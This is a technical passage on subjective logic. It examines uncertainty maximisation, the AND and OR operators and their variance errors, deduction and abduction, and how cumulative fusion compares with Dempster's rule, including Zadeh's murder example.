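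This procedure keeps the projected probability and the base rate fixed and converts as much belief and disbelief as possible into uncertainty. Since b = P − a·u and d = 1 − P − (1 − a)·u, and neither can be negative, the largest possible value of u is the smaller of

P / a and (1 − P) / (1 − a)

Maximising uncertainty while holding P fixed moves the opinion's point up its projector in the opinion triangle until it reaches a side, where at least one of b and d is zero. If P = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the upper limits on u are P/a = 1.6 and (1 − P)/(1 − a) = 0.4. The smaller limit applies, so the maximised opinion (b, d, u, a) is (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0.5). In the Oswald example, P and a are both 1/2, so the maximised opinion is vacuous (u = 1).

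| Evidence, with a = 0.5 | Masses (b, d, u) from counts | After maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 for, 1 against | (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.6, 0, 0.4) |
| 10 for, 10 against | (0.455, 0.455, 0.091) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 500 for, 500 against | (0.499, 0.499, 0.002) | (0, 0, 1) |
| none | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

After maximisation, u depends only on P and a, so it no longer measures the amount of evidence, and balanced evidence gives the same opinion as no evidence. Dissonance also disappears, because the smaller of b and d is always zero. This is a problem for recording conflicting evidence in a criminal case, where the distinction between vacuity and dissonance seems most useful.

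The procedure has a fairly good defence in Oswald's case. Suppose a detective has weighed ten clues that point to his guilt and ten equally strong clues that point to his innocence, while a newcomer has heard nothing about the case. Both put the probability of guilt at 1/2. They then learn of a clue that is three times as likely if Oswald is guilty as if he is innocent. If this clue is independent of the earlier ones, given his guilt or innocence, Bayes' rule moves both of them to 3/4, so the detective's twenty clues give her no reason to move less than the newcomer.

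Basing opinions on counts would work badly here. Two favourable observations would move the newcomer from 1/2 to 3/4 but the detective only to 13/24, or about 0.54. That smaller change makes sense for Ada, who learned about a stable rate from her earlier tosses. The detective's clues bear on a single fact, and clues on opposite sides cancel, so treating her opinion as vacuous gives the right update.

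The difference between the detective and the newcomer still matters for other purposes. The detective can tell whether the new clue merely repeats an old one, and she knows which lines of inquiry have already failed. Someone deciding whether to pay for another month of investigation would want to know that she already has twenty clues, which the opinion (0, 0, 1, 0.5) does not record.

With more than two answers, maximisation can also assign belief to an answer that the evidence never singled out. Jøsang and colleagues' 2010 paper describes a naval analyst trying to identify a submarine. She puts a mass of 0.15 on one type, 0.50 on a pair of types, 0.20 on another pair and 0.15 on the whole frame of five. The only type in both pairs gets a projected probability of 0.51. The limit on u is now the smallest ratio of projected probability to base rate, which is 0.0075/0.05 = 0.15 (0.16 in the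 paper because of rounding). At that limit, the type in both pairs still has a belief of about 0.46, although none of the intelligence reports identified it specifically. This happens because the procedure starts from the projected probabilities, which have already divided up the masses on the pairs.

The line between repeatable and unrepeatable events is also not always clear. Suppose Ada's coin has landed once more and is lying under a cup. The result is a specific past event that someone could discover, which fits the 2018 paper's description of epistemic uncertainty. Maximisation would then replace her nearly dogmatic opinion with a vacuous one, as if she had never tossed the coin. If she instead treated the toss as one of a long series, her thousand observations would still count. The same evidence therefore gives a u of 1 or 0.002, depending on how she classifies the event.

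## Logical operations on opinions and their errors

An engineer may have evidence about each part of a machine but none about the whole machine. Subjective logic has versions of NOT, AND and OR that turn opinions about the parts into an opinion about the whole. The resulting opinion's projected probability agrees with ordinary probability theory when the parts are independent. Its uncertainty mass is less reliable, especially when interpreted as the spread of a Beta distribution.

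### NOT, AND and OR

NOT swaps belief and disbelief, so an opinion (b, d, u, a) about x becomes (d, b, u, 1 − a) about not-x. The base rate has to change to 1 − a because the projected probabilities of x and not-x must sum to 1.

To compute AND, Jøsang multiplied the mass functions of two propositions from separate frames. In his 2001 example, an industrial process works only if two subprocesses both work. An engineer's opinion is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5) about x, the proposition that the first subprocess works, and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5) about y, the proposition that the second works. Each opinion has three masses, so there are nine products.

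| | y: 0.1 | not-y: 0.8 | uncommitted: 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x: 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| not-x: 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| uncommitted: 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Only the 0.08 in the top left corner supports "x and y". Any product that involves not-x or not-y counts against it, and these sum to 0.82. The other three products, which sum to 0.10, leave the matter open. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the two opinions, the general rule is

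b = b₁b₂

d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂

u = b₁u₂ + u₁b₂ + u₁u₂

a = (b₁u₂a₂ + u₁a₁b₂ + u₁a₁u₂a₂) / u

The last formula is the 2001 method of constructing a base rate, applied to the product. Here it gives 0.0475/0.10 = 0.475, so the opinion about the whole process is (0.08, 0.82, 0.10, 0.475). Its projected probability is 0.1275, which is also the product of the two projected probabilities, 0.85 and 0.15. This always holds, because

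b + a·u = b₁b₂ + b₁u₂a₂ + u₁a₁b₂ + u₁a₁u₂a₂ = (b₁ + a₁u₁)(b₂ + a₂u₂)

OR uses the same nine products but sorts them differently:

b = b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂

d = d₁d₂

u = d₁u₂ + u₁d₂ + u₁u₂

For OR, the base rate again makes the projected probability correct, here P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂. If the process needed only one working subprocess, the opinion would be (0.82, 0.08, 0.10, 0.525), with a projected probability of 0.8725. De Morgan's laws hold, so the engineer gets the same answer by applying AND to the two negations and then negating the result. For absolute opinions, the rules reproduce the truth tables of ordinary logic. Baldwin's support logic, an older system, had the same AND and OR without the base rate.

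That base rate caused trouble once Jøsang began to treat a as a prior probability. If each subprocess has a prior of 1/2 and they are independent, the prior for both working is 1/4, not 0.475. In 2004 Jøsang and David McAnally published a new multiplication operator that sets a = a₁a₂. The formulas that Zennaro and colleagues give for it amount to keeping the disbelief from the old rule and moving a mass m from uncertainty to belief:

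m = [(1 − a₁)a₂b₁u₂ + a₁(1 − a₂)u₁b₂] / (1 − a₁a₂)

For the industrial process, m is 0.03, so the opinion becomes (0.11, 0.82, 0.07, 0.25) and the projected probability stays at 0.1275. This is the "normal" reduction applied to a product. Dezert and colleagues' complaint about that reduction also applies here, because belief has risen from 0.08 to 0.11 with no new evidence.

### The spread of a product

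Now suppose the two opinions represent Beta distributions over the subprocesses' success rates, p₁ and p₂. The success rate of the whole process is p₁p₂. Both versions of AND get the mean of p₁p₂ right, but neither uses its variance.

The simplest test is an engineer who knows nothing about either rate and gives each a flat distribution. The product is at most z if p₁ is at most z, or if p₁ is larger and p₂ is at most z/p₁. The probability of this is

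z + ∫ (z/p) dp, from p = z to 1, which equals z − z ln z

Differentiating gives the density −ln z. The mean is 1/4, and the variance is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144, or about 0.049. Both versions of AND turn the two vacuous opinions into (0, 0, 1, 0.25), which corresponds to Beta(0.5, 1.5). This distribution has the right mean but a larger variance, 0.0625.

Jøsang noticed the mismatch in 2001 and listed possible causes, including an error in calculating the density. The calculation is correct, but a product of two Beta variables does not generally have a Beta distribution, so no opinion could match it exactly. An opinion could still match its mean and variance. Beta(5/7, 15/7) does so, and with a base rate of 1/4 it corresponds to the opinion (0.075, 0.225, 0.70, 0.25).

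This opinion is reasonable as a statement about rates, because two flat distributions do imply something about the product of the rates, for instance that it exceeds 1/2 with a probability of only 15 per cent. It looks odd as a mass function, because it commits 0.30 of the engineer's belief when she has no evidence about either subprocess. In this case, a rule for AND can't both preserve total ignorance and get the variance right.

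The relative difference can be larger than in this example, which Jøsang also thought showed the largest difference possible. With two vacuous opinions whose base rates are 0.1, the true variance is 0.0015 and the operator's is 0.0033, more than twice as large. The variance can also come out too small, as it does with the 2004 rule in the industrial example.

| Rule for AND | Opinion | Standard deviation |
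|---|---|---|
| 2001 | (0.08, 0.82, 0.10, 0.475) | 0.073 |
| 2004 | (0.11, 0.82, 0.07, 0.25) | 0.061 |
| Matching the true variance | (0.106, 0.808, 0.085, 0.25) | 0.068 |

For questions with more than two answers, a further difficulty is that multiplying opinions can put mass on a group of answers, which a multinomial opinion does not allow. Jøsang and O'Hara (2010), in *Multiplication of Multinomial Subjective Opinions*, use the example of a genetically engineered egg. One sensor's opinion about its sex has masses of 0.8 on male, 0.1 on female and 0.1 uncommitted. Another's opinion about its mutation has 0.7 on type S, 0.1 on type T and 0.2 uncommitted. The product puts 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on "male, with either mutation", which is a group of two answers.

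Jøsang and O'Hara offer two ways to reassign such masses. Both give "male with mutation S" a projected probability of 0.629, but the first leaves an uncertainty mass of 0.02 and the second leaves 0.09. They recommend the second because it preserves more uncertainty. The first is clearly too confident, because with W = 2 its uncertainty mass corresponds to 98 observations, while the sensors' opinions correspond to only 18 and 8. If the opinions represent Beta distributions, even 0.09 is too low, because matching the variance of the probability of "male with mutation S" requires an uncertainty mass of about 0.15.

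### How large the error usually is

Zennaro and colleagues measured the error of the 2004 operator by simulation. They drew random pairs of opinions, with b, d and u spread evenly over the opinion triangle and base rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. For each pair, they measured the area between the curves of the operator's Beta distribution and the true distribution of the product, which they estimated from up to 100,000 random draws. They repeated this 100 times.

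On average, about 90 per cent of the operator's distribution overlapped with the true one, but the overlap varied a lot from pair to pair. A Beta distribution with the correct mean and variance did better, at about 95 per cent. A normal distribution did worst, partly because it puts some probability below 0 and above 1. When Zennaro and colleagues multiplied up to five opinions in a row, the errors of both Beta methods grew slowly.

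They also tested the two flat distributions, which the 2004 paper had treated as the worst case. The area between the curves was 0.21 for the operator, an overlap of about 90 per cent, and 0.04 for the matched Beta distribution. The operator's error in this case was about average rather than the worst.

Speed is one of the main arguments for subjective logic's operators, and it holds against simulation. It doesn't hold against the matched Beta distribution, which needs only the two means and the two variances, v₁ and v₂:

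variance of p₁p₂ = P₁²v₂ + P₂²v₁ + v₁v₂

Like the operator, this takes a small, fixed number of arithmetic steps. Zennaro and colleagues, who include Jøsang, conclude that the matched distribution seems to be the best choice on average when computing power is limited.

### When the parts are not independent

All these rules assume independence, which can fail even for two tosses of the same coin. Ben has never tossed his possibly bent coin, so his opinion about each of the next two tosses is vacuous. AND gives two heads a probability of 1/4. But both tosses depend on the same unknown rate p, and the average of p² under his flat distribution is 1/3. This is higher than 1/4 because heads on the first toss should make Ben expect heads more strongly on the second. The answer 1/4 would be right for two different coins about which he knew nothing.

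The same problem appears when a proposition occurs twice in a formula. In ordinary logic, "x and (y or z)" is equivalent to "(x and y) or (x and z)". In subjective logic the two can have different projected probabilities. If x, y and z are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, the first formula gives 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375. The second gives 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 0.4375, because OR is computed as if "x and y" and "x and z" were independent, although both depend on x. Jøsang notes that only the first is correct. An analyst therefore has to rearrange a formula so that each proposition appears once, which is not always possible.

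Two ways of calculating the same probability can give equal means but different variances. If y and z are mutually exclusive, one can add their probabilities instead of using OR, and p₁(p₂ + p₃) then has the same mean as p₁p₂ + p₁p₃. But adding the variances of p₁p₂ and p₁p₃ as though the products were independent leaves out 2P₂P₃v₁, which comes from their shared factor p₁.

### Matching variances in longer calculations

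*Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* (Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) replaces the standard operators for addition, multiplication and division with ones that match the mean and variance at each step, but still assumes that the inputs to each step are independent. *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and keeps a table of covariances, which record how the uncertain quantities in a calculation vary together.

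In a burglar alarm example, a burglary has a mean probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2. Either sets off the alarm, so it sounds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. John calls if he hears it, which he does with mean probability 0.7. The probability that he calls is therefore 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196, and the probability of a burglary and a call is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. If John calls, the probability of a burglary is 0.07/0.196 = 0.357. The probability that John hears the alarm cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so uncertainty about it should not affect the result. A method that treats the numerator and denominator as independent counts that uncertainty twice.

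In the 2021 experiments, Cerutti and colleagues chose the true probabilities at random, generated a limited number of observations from them, and formed opinions from the observations. They then used each method to answer questions about who smokes and who has asthma in a small network of friends. Over 1,000 runs, they compared the typical size of each method's errors with the size predicted by its variances.

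| Method | Actual error, 10 observations | Predicted error, 10 observations | Actual error, 100 observations | Predicted error, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard subjective logic | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| Matched variances, independence assumed | 0.107 | 0.141 | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| Matched variances with covariances | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.035 | 0.036 |

The standard operators were somewhat overconfident here and more so in a test on a Bayesian network, where the actual error with ten observations was 0.208 and the predicted error was 0.156. Matching variances under the independence assumption made the predicted errors too large. Tracking covariances nearly removed the difference between predicted and actual errors. Simulation did about as well, but Cerutti and colleagues found that it needed more than 200 samples to estimate the uncertainty as accurately.

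The larger actual errors of standard subjective logic probably come from division, since its addition and multiplication give the correct means. Subjective logic defines division only for opinions that meet several conditions, and when these were not met, the program substituted a vacuous opinion with a probability of 1/2. Part of the poor result may therefore come from that substitute, but a user who needs a conditional probability would also find division undefined in such cases.

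### Deduction

Deduction starts with an opinion about x and two conditional opinions, one about y if x is true and one about y if x is false. In ordinary probability, the answer is

P(y) = P(y | x) · P(x) + P(y | not-x) · P(not-x)

Jøsang's operator takes a weighted average of three opinions about y. It weights the opinion that applies if x is true by the belief in x, the opinion that applies if x is false by the disbelief in x, and the opinion of someone who knows nothing about x by the uncertainty about x. The third opinion's projected probability comes from the formula above, with the base rate of x in place of P(x). Its belief is at least the smaller of the two conditional beliefs, its disbelief is at least the smaller of the two conditional disbeliefs, and its uncertainty is as large as possible within those limits.

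Take the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5) about x, from seven successes and one failure. Let the conditional opinions be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5) if x is true and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5) if it is false. Their projected probabilities are 0.85 and 0.25, so someone who knew nothing about x would put y at 0.55. The most uncertain opinion that the limits allow is (0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.5). Averaging the three gives

b = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.61

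d = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.15

u = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.24

The projected probability is 0.73, as the ordinary formula requires, but the standard deviation is 0.145 rather than the 0.103 implied by the three Beta distributions. Matching the implied variance would cut the uncertainty mass from 0.24 to 0.11.

In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2013), Kaplan, Şensoy and colleagues found the same excess in simulations. They set the true probability of y at 0.8 if x is true and 0.1 if x is false, and varied the probability of x from 0 to 1. Simulated observers formed opinions from 10 observations of x and 100 for each conditional. Over 100 runs at each setting, standard deduction overstated the spread of its errors, while a version that matched the variance predicted the spread well. Both versions made the same errors because they have the same projected probability.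 Kaplan and colleagues had no general proof, but in every case they examined, standard deduction gave at least as much uncertainty as the matched version. Standard deduction is too cautious, whereas the longer calculations were overconfident, so no single correction would fix both.

### Reasoning backwards

People often need to reason in the other direction, from a symptom to its cause, which Jøsang calls abduction. It uses Bayes' rule to turn opinions about y given x into opinions about x given y, then applies deduction. The base rate of x serves as the prior, and the projected probabilities of the conditional opinions replace known likelihoods. This determines the projected probability of the result but not its uncertainty mass, which needs a separate rule.

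Suppose the doctor whose patient has a 1 per cent chance of infection uses a new test. In trials, all 18 infected people tested positive and all 18 healthy people tested negative. With W = 2 and base rates of 1/2, her opinion that an infected person will test positive is (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.5), and her opinion that a healthy person will is (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5). The projected probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. If her patient tests positive, the probability that he is infected is

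0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.161

If the result is hard to read and she is only 90 per cent sure it is positive, deduction lowers this to about 0.145.

The 0.161 depends heavily on a false-positive rate that she hardly knows. The middle 90 per cent of her distribution for that rate runs from about 0.003 to 0.146. At the low end, 78 per cent of people who test positive would be infected, and at the high end only 6 per cent. The average share over her whole distribution is about 0.29. This correctly estimates the long-run share of positive results that come from infected people, while 0.161 is the correct probability for this patient, whose positive result is some evidence that false positives are common. A Beta distribution for the long-run share should therefore have a mean of 0.29, but an opinion with a projected probability of 0.161 gives it a mean of 0.161. The variance-matching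 methods of Cerutti and colleagues have the same limitation, because they approximate the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages.

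## Combining two opinions about the same question

Two people may hold opinions about the same proposition, for instance because they watched the same machine on different days. Cumulative fusion, subjective logic's main rule for merging such opinions, adds the evidence behind them. Dempster's rule multiplies masses instead and often gives a different result. Which result is right depends on what the masses represent.

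### Adding the evidence

One inspector has seen a machine succeed seven times and fail once. Another, on a different day, has seen it succeed twice and fail four times. With W = 2, their belief, disbelief and uncertainty are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Together they have seen nine successes and five failures, so the fused opinion is (9/16, 5/16, 2/16), or (0.5625, 0.3125, 0.125).

The masses alone are enough to calculate this. Since r = W·b/u and s = W·d/u, adding the counts gives

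r = W · (b₁/u₁ + b₂/u₂)

s = W · (d₁/u₁ + d₂/u₂)

Converting these totals back into masses and multiplying top and bottom by u₁u₂ gives

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / K

d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / K

u = u₁u₂ / K

K = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂

The prior weight W has cancelled, so the choice of W affects only the conversion between counts and masses, as Jøsang points out in *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion* (2006). The two inspectors must still have used the same W, or their masses would not be comparable.

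Bayes' rule gives the same result. Someone who starts with the flat prior Beta(1, 1) and sees all fourteen trials ends up with Beta(10, 6), whose mean of 0.625 is the projected probability of the fused opinion. Adding the parameters of the inspectors' own distributions, Beta(8, 2) and Beta(3, 5), would give Beta(11, 7), in which the prior counts as four observations instead of two. Adding the two r values and the two s values avoids this because they exclude the prior.

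Bayes' rule can't be used when the two people start from different base rates, because the imaginary observer who saw everything needs a single prior. Jøsang averages the base rates, weighting each in proportion to that person's evidence. He admits that this rests on "technical considerations" and not on statistics. He reasoned that whoever has seen the most evidence should also know best what the possible answers are.

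That made some sense when the base rate was a count of answers, but it can give very wrong results when the base rate is a prior probability. Suppose an engineer knows from thousands of similar pumps that they fail on one start in a hundred, but she has never seen this pump. A technician who uses the default base rate of 1/2 has seen it fail on its only start. The engineer has no evidence about this pump, so her base rate gets no weight. The fused probability of failure on the next start is 0.67, but it would be 0.34 with her base rate. *Subjective Logic Encodings*, a 2025 paper on training data, still uses the same averaging formula.

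### The same masses under Dempster's rule

When there are only two answers, Dempster's rule produces nine products.

| | Second opinion: b₂ | Second opinion: d₂ | Second opinion: u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opinion: b₁ | x | conflict | x |
| First opinion: d₁ | conflict | not-x | not-x |
| First opinion: u₁ | x | not-x | uncommitted |

Dempster's rule discards the two conflicting products and rescales the rest. Cumulative fusion uses only the five products in the last row and the last column, which sum to K. The two formulas therefore differ only in that Dempster's rule also assigns the agreement products, b₁b₂ to x and d₁d₂ to not-x.

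Jøsang compares Dempster's rule with cumulative fusion on two opinions about x, each with belief 0.9, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.1. The product of the two beliefs is 0.81, the two products of one opinion's belief and the other's uncertainty add up to 0.18, and the product of the two uncertainties is 0.01. Dempster's rule gives x a belief of 0.81 + 0.18 = 0.99. Cumulative fusion leaves out the 0.81 and gives 0.18/(0.18 + 0.01) = 0.947.

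If the second opinion is (0, 0.9, 0.1) instead, the two opinions have no belief in common, so the rules give the same result, with 9/19 assigned to x, 9/19 to not-x and 1/19 to neither. The results differ once a third opinion is added.

| Opinions combined | Cumulative fusion (b, d, u) | Dempster's rule (b, d, u) |
|---|---|---|
| Two of (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.947, 0, 0.053) | (0.99, 0, 0.01) |
| One of (0.9, 0, 0.1), one of (0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.474, 0.474, 0.053) | (0.474, 0.474, 0.053) |
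| Two of (0.9, 0, 0.1), one of (0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.643, 0.321, 0.036) | (0.908, 0.083, 0.009) |

### Frequencies and single facts

With W = 2, an opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1) is equivalent to 18 successes and no failures. Adding the evidence from two such opinions gives 36 successes and a belief of 36/38, or about 0.947. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.99, which corresponds to 198 successes. If the opinions came from watching a machine, that would be 162 more successes than the observers saw.

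In *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) adds a second witness, Sally, to his story of the tree limb on the car. Betty and Sally are each reliable with probability 0.9, independently, and both say that a limb fell. If at least one of them is reliable, a limb did fall. Hooper's formula for agreeing witnesses gives this a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, so 0.947 would be too low here.

If Sally says that no limb fell, the two women can't both be reliable. Ruling that case out, as with the thermometer and the skin test, gives 9/19, 9/19 and 1/19. A machine with eighteen successes and eighteen failures gives the same three numbers, but in that case they mean that it works about half the time. A third witness who sides with Betty should have a large effect, because two people now contradict Sally, but eighteen more successes should raise the machine's estimated success rate only to about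 two thirds.

The difference grows with the amount of evidence. If someone treats each toss of a coin as a witness with a reliability of 0.1 and combines 600 heads and 400 tails by Dempster's rule, their belief that the next toss will land heads is less than one billionth short of 1. This is absurd for a coin, though it might be fair for a thousand independent witnesses to a single fact who split 600 to 400. Cumulative fusion gives a belief of 0.599 for the coin.

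In 2001 Jøsang thought that cumulative fusion seemed "to give the most correct result" if beliefs come from counted evidence. By 2006 he held that cumulative fusion and Dempster's rule apply to different situations, so comparing them on the same example is strictly meaningless. His example has two sensors that observe a factory at different times. Each reports a belief of 0.99 that parts come out correct, with an uncertainty of 0.01, which is equivalent to observing 198 correct parts. Cumulative fusion halves the uncertainty to about 0.005. Dempster's rule reduces it to 0.0001, which is equivalent to observing almost 20,000 correct parts.

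### The complaint about agreement

Dezert and colleagues call the construction of cumulative fusion "totally illogical". The product b₁u₂ counts towards x because intersecting x with the whole frame gives x. Intersecting x with itself also gives x, so they argue that b₁b₂ should count too. They show that K equals Dempster's divisor, 1 − κ, minus the two agreement products, b₁b₂ and d₁d₂. Cumulative fusion therefore removes agreement in the same way as conflict.

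Their algebra is right, but it assumes that b₁u₂ stands for a joint event in which the first source supports x and the second has nothing to say. In the count derivation, the product only comes from putting two fractions over a common denominator:

b₁/u₁ + b₂/u₂ = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁u₂)

The rule accounts for agreement by adding up the observations that agree, without intersecting the opinions. For example, combining two opinions of (0.9, 0, 0.1) raises belief from 0.9 to 0.947. Adding the product b₁b₂ as well would count some of those observations again.

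Dezert and colleagues conclude that there is probably a flaw in the rule for adding Beta evidence, the mapping from opinions to Beta distributions, or both. The addition is ordinary Bayesian updating, so it is not flawed. The mapping is open to doubt when the opinions don't come from counted observations. For Betty and Sally, the masses are probabilities of reliability, so multiplying them is correct and leaving out the 0.81 loses information. The criticism therefore holds for testimony about a single fact, but not for pooled observations, which the rule was designed to handle.

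### Zadeh's murder case

Lotfi Zadeh attacked Dempster's rule with an example in which the sources disagree almost completely. The version Jøsang uses has three suspects and two witnesses. The first witness assigns 0.99 to Peter and 0.01 to Paul, and the second assigns 0.99 to Mary and 0.01 to Paul. All the products conflict except the one for Paul, which is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Rescaling turns that into 1, so the combined opinion is that Paul is certainly guilty, although both witnesses thought this very unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given Paul one chance in a million.

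Jøsang then takes 0.01 from each witness's main suspect and moves it to the whole frame.

| Mass on | Witnesses 1 and 2, original | Dempster's rule | Cumulative fusion | Witnesses 1 and 2, revised | Dempster's rule | Cumulative fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 0.99 and 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.98 and 0 | 0.490 | 0.492 |
| Paul | 0.01 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
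| Mary | 0 and 0.99 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 and 0.98 | 0.490 | 0.492 |
| All three | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Paul's share under Dempster's rule drops from 1 to 0.015, and the two rules now nearly agree. If each witness instead moves only 0.0001 to the whole frame, each suspect ends up with about a third.

This sensitivity suggests that the zeros cause the result. By assigning zero to Mary and leaving no mass uncommitted, the first witness treats her as certainly innocent. The second witness does the same for Peter. If both are right, only Paul is left, however unlikely he seemed. Bayes' rule with equal priors and independent evidence also gives him a probability of 1. Jøsang blames the witnesses' dogmatic masses, which he considers philosophically meaningless, and says that no rule could be expected to give a sensible answer.

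*Zadeh Example*, a worked example for a statistical software package, reports a similar defence that Rolf Haenni made in 2005. It uses Zadeh's original medical case, where one doctor is almost sure of meningitis, another is almost sure of concussion, and both give a brain tumour 0.01. Each doctor leaves out the other's main diagnosis. The example therefore gives each doctor a separate frame of two diseases and assumes that at least one doctor is right, not that both are. The combined mass function has 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", and the plausibility of a tumour is only about 0.02.

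The defence shows that the result of Dempster's rule follows from the premises, but not that anyone should accept those premises. The conflict κ is 0.9999, and an investigator who saw that figure would suspect a mistaken witness before she arrested Paul. After rescaling, the figure no longer appears in the result. Smets preferred a version of the rule that skips rescaling and leaves the 0.9999 on the empty set, as a sign that the culprit may not be on the list.

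In his 2006 paper, Jøsang says that cumulative fusion seems more natural than Dempster's rule for this court case. Its answer looks reasonable here because the witnesses disagree. But a murder happens once, so their reports are not samples for estimating a rate. If two independent witnesses, each reliable with probability 0.9, both named Peter, cumulative fusion would understate the case against him for the same reason it did with Betty and Sally.

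In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter with an electric circuit in which three lamps stand for the three diagnoses. One branch sends about 32.5 milliamps through the first lamp and 3.6 through the third, and another sends the same currents through the second and third. With both branches on, the lamps get 45, 45 and 10 per cent of the total current. They conclude that "natural physical fusion does not follow" Dempster's rule.

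The experiment shows only that currents add. Observations of a frequency also add, which is why the circuit matches an average and comes close to cumulative fusion. The circuit has no bearing on whether two doctors' reports about one patient should combine in that way. Agreement also doesn't raise an average, since two sources that both give 0.9 still average 0.9. In this respect, the circuit is a less natural model of evidence than the rule that Dezert and colleagues called illogical.

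### Opinions with no uncertainty

Zadeh's original witnesses hold dogmatic opinions, meaning opinions with no uncertainty, and for two of these the fusion formula gives 0/0. The 2001 paper excludes this case. Jøsang describes uncertainty there as room for influence, so two people with no uncertainty can't reach a consensus. He adds that if two opinions really were certain, they would have to be the same.

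Later versions take a limit as both uncertainties shrink to zero. The result is a weighted average of the beliefs:

b = γ·b₁ + (1 − γ)·b₂, where γ is the limit of u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

The weights depend on how fast each uncertainty shrinks toward zero, which the opinions do not record. Suppose one dogmatic opinion has a belief of 0.9 and the other 0.5. If they represent equal amounts of evidence, the average is 0.7. If the first represents three times as much evidence, the average is 0.8. Dezert and colleagues object that the ratio of two zeros is undefined, though they don't consider this serious, because making the two uncertainties equal gives a simple average. An analyst who averages opinions in pairs must also keep track of the weights, or the answer will depend on the order. Beliefs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 average 0.6, but averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third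 gives 0.525.

When only one opinion is dogmatic, the fused opinion is equal to it. Fusing (0.5, 0.5, 0) with (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), because the first opinion is equivalent to infinitely many observations and the second to only eight. Dempster's rule gives (0.75, 0.25, 0), which is a reasonable update for a person who was sure that a fact had a chance of exactly 1/2 and then heard from a witness. But a person who is certain of a coin's long-run rate should ignore eight more tosses.

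### Evidence that overlaps

Both rules assume that the sources are independent. If two inspectors watched the same eight trials, cumulative fusion would count sixteen. Jøsang (2009), in *Fission of Opinions in Subjective Logic*, recommends averaging fusion for observers who watched during the same period. It takes the mean of their counts instead of the sum, which gives

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂)

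u = 2u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

Averaging two identical opinions gives the same opinion. If the inspectors' opinions of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) came from the same day's work, averaging their evidence would give 4.5 successes and 2.5 failures, or the opinion (0.5, 0.278, 0.222).

Averaging suits two people who examined the same evidence and interpreted it differently. It works badly when one of them saw less evidence than the other. Averaging the inspector's opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) with the vacuous opinion of a colleague who saw no trials halves her counts and raises the uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.333. This discards four trials' worth of her evidence, even though he has no evidence against it. The right total here is the number of distinct trials that anyone saw. For partly overlapping evidence, Jøsang combines the two kinds of fusion, which requires an extra number for the degree of dependence.

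An analyst who finds, after fusing opinions, that she included a source twice can subtract its counts. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* gives formulas for this. In its example, the fused opinion (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) corresponds to 36 successes and 2 failures, and one contributor's opinion (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) corresponds to 7 successes and 1 failure. Subtracting leaves 29 successes and 1 failure, or (0.906, 0.031, 0.063). The paper prints a belief of 0.93, which must be an error because its three masses then add up to 1.02.

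Witnesses' testimony can overlap even when they have never spoken to each other. In another of Shafer's examples, Betty and Sally each report hearing a burglar, but both may have heard a dog. He therefore treats the dog as a separate question instead of combining their reports directly. Suppose a dog accounts for half of each woman's 0.1 chance of being unreliable. With probability 0.05 there is a dog and neither report is reliable. Otherwise each woman is independently reliable with probability 0.9/0.95. Compared with treating the reports as fully independent, the chance that neither is reliable rises from 0.01 to about 0.053, and belief in a burglar falls from 0.99 to 0.947. Cumulative fusion also gives 0.947, but only because the dog accounts for exactly half of the unreliability.

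If nobody can identify the common cause, Cattaneo suggests a cautious alternative in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*. Among the combinations that a generalised form of Dempster's rule allows, he picks those with the least conflict, and from these the least committed one. For two witnesses who agree and are each reliable with probability 0.9, this leaves belief at 0.9, as if one had repeated the other.

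*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) applies cumulative fusion to the labels that different people give the same item of training data. If the aim is to learn how labels vary from person to person, each annotator is a separate observation, so it makes sense to add them. But if the aim is to find the one correct label, all the annotators could make the same mistake on a misleading item, and the uncertainty mass would still approach zero as their number grew.

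### Opinions as constraints

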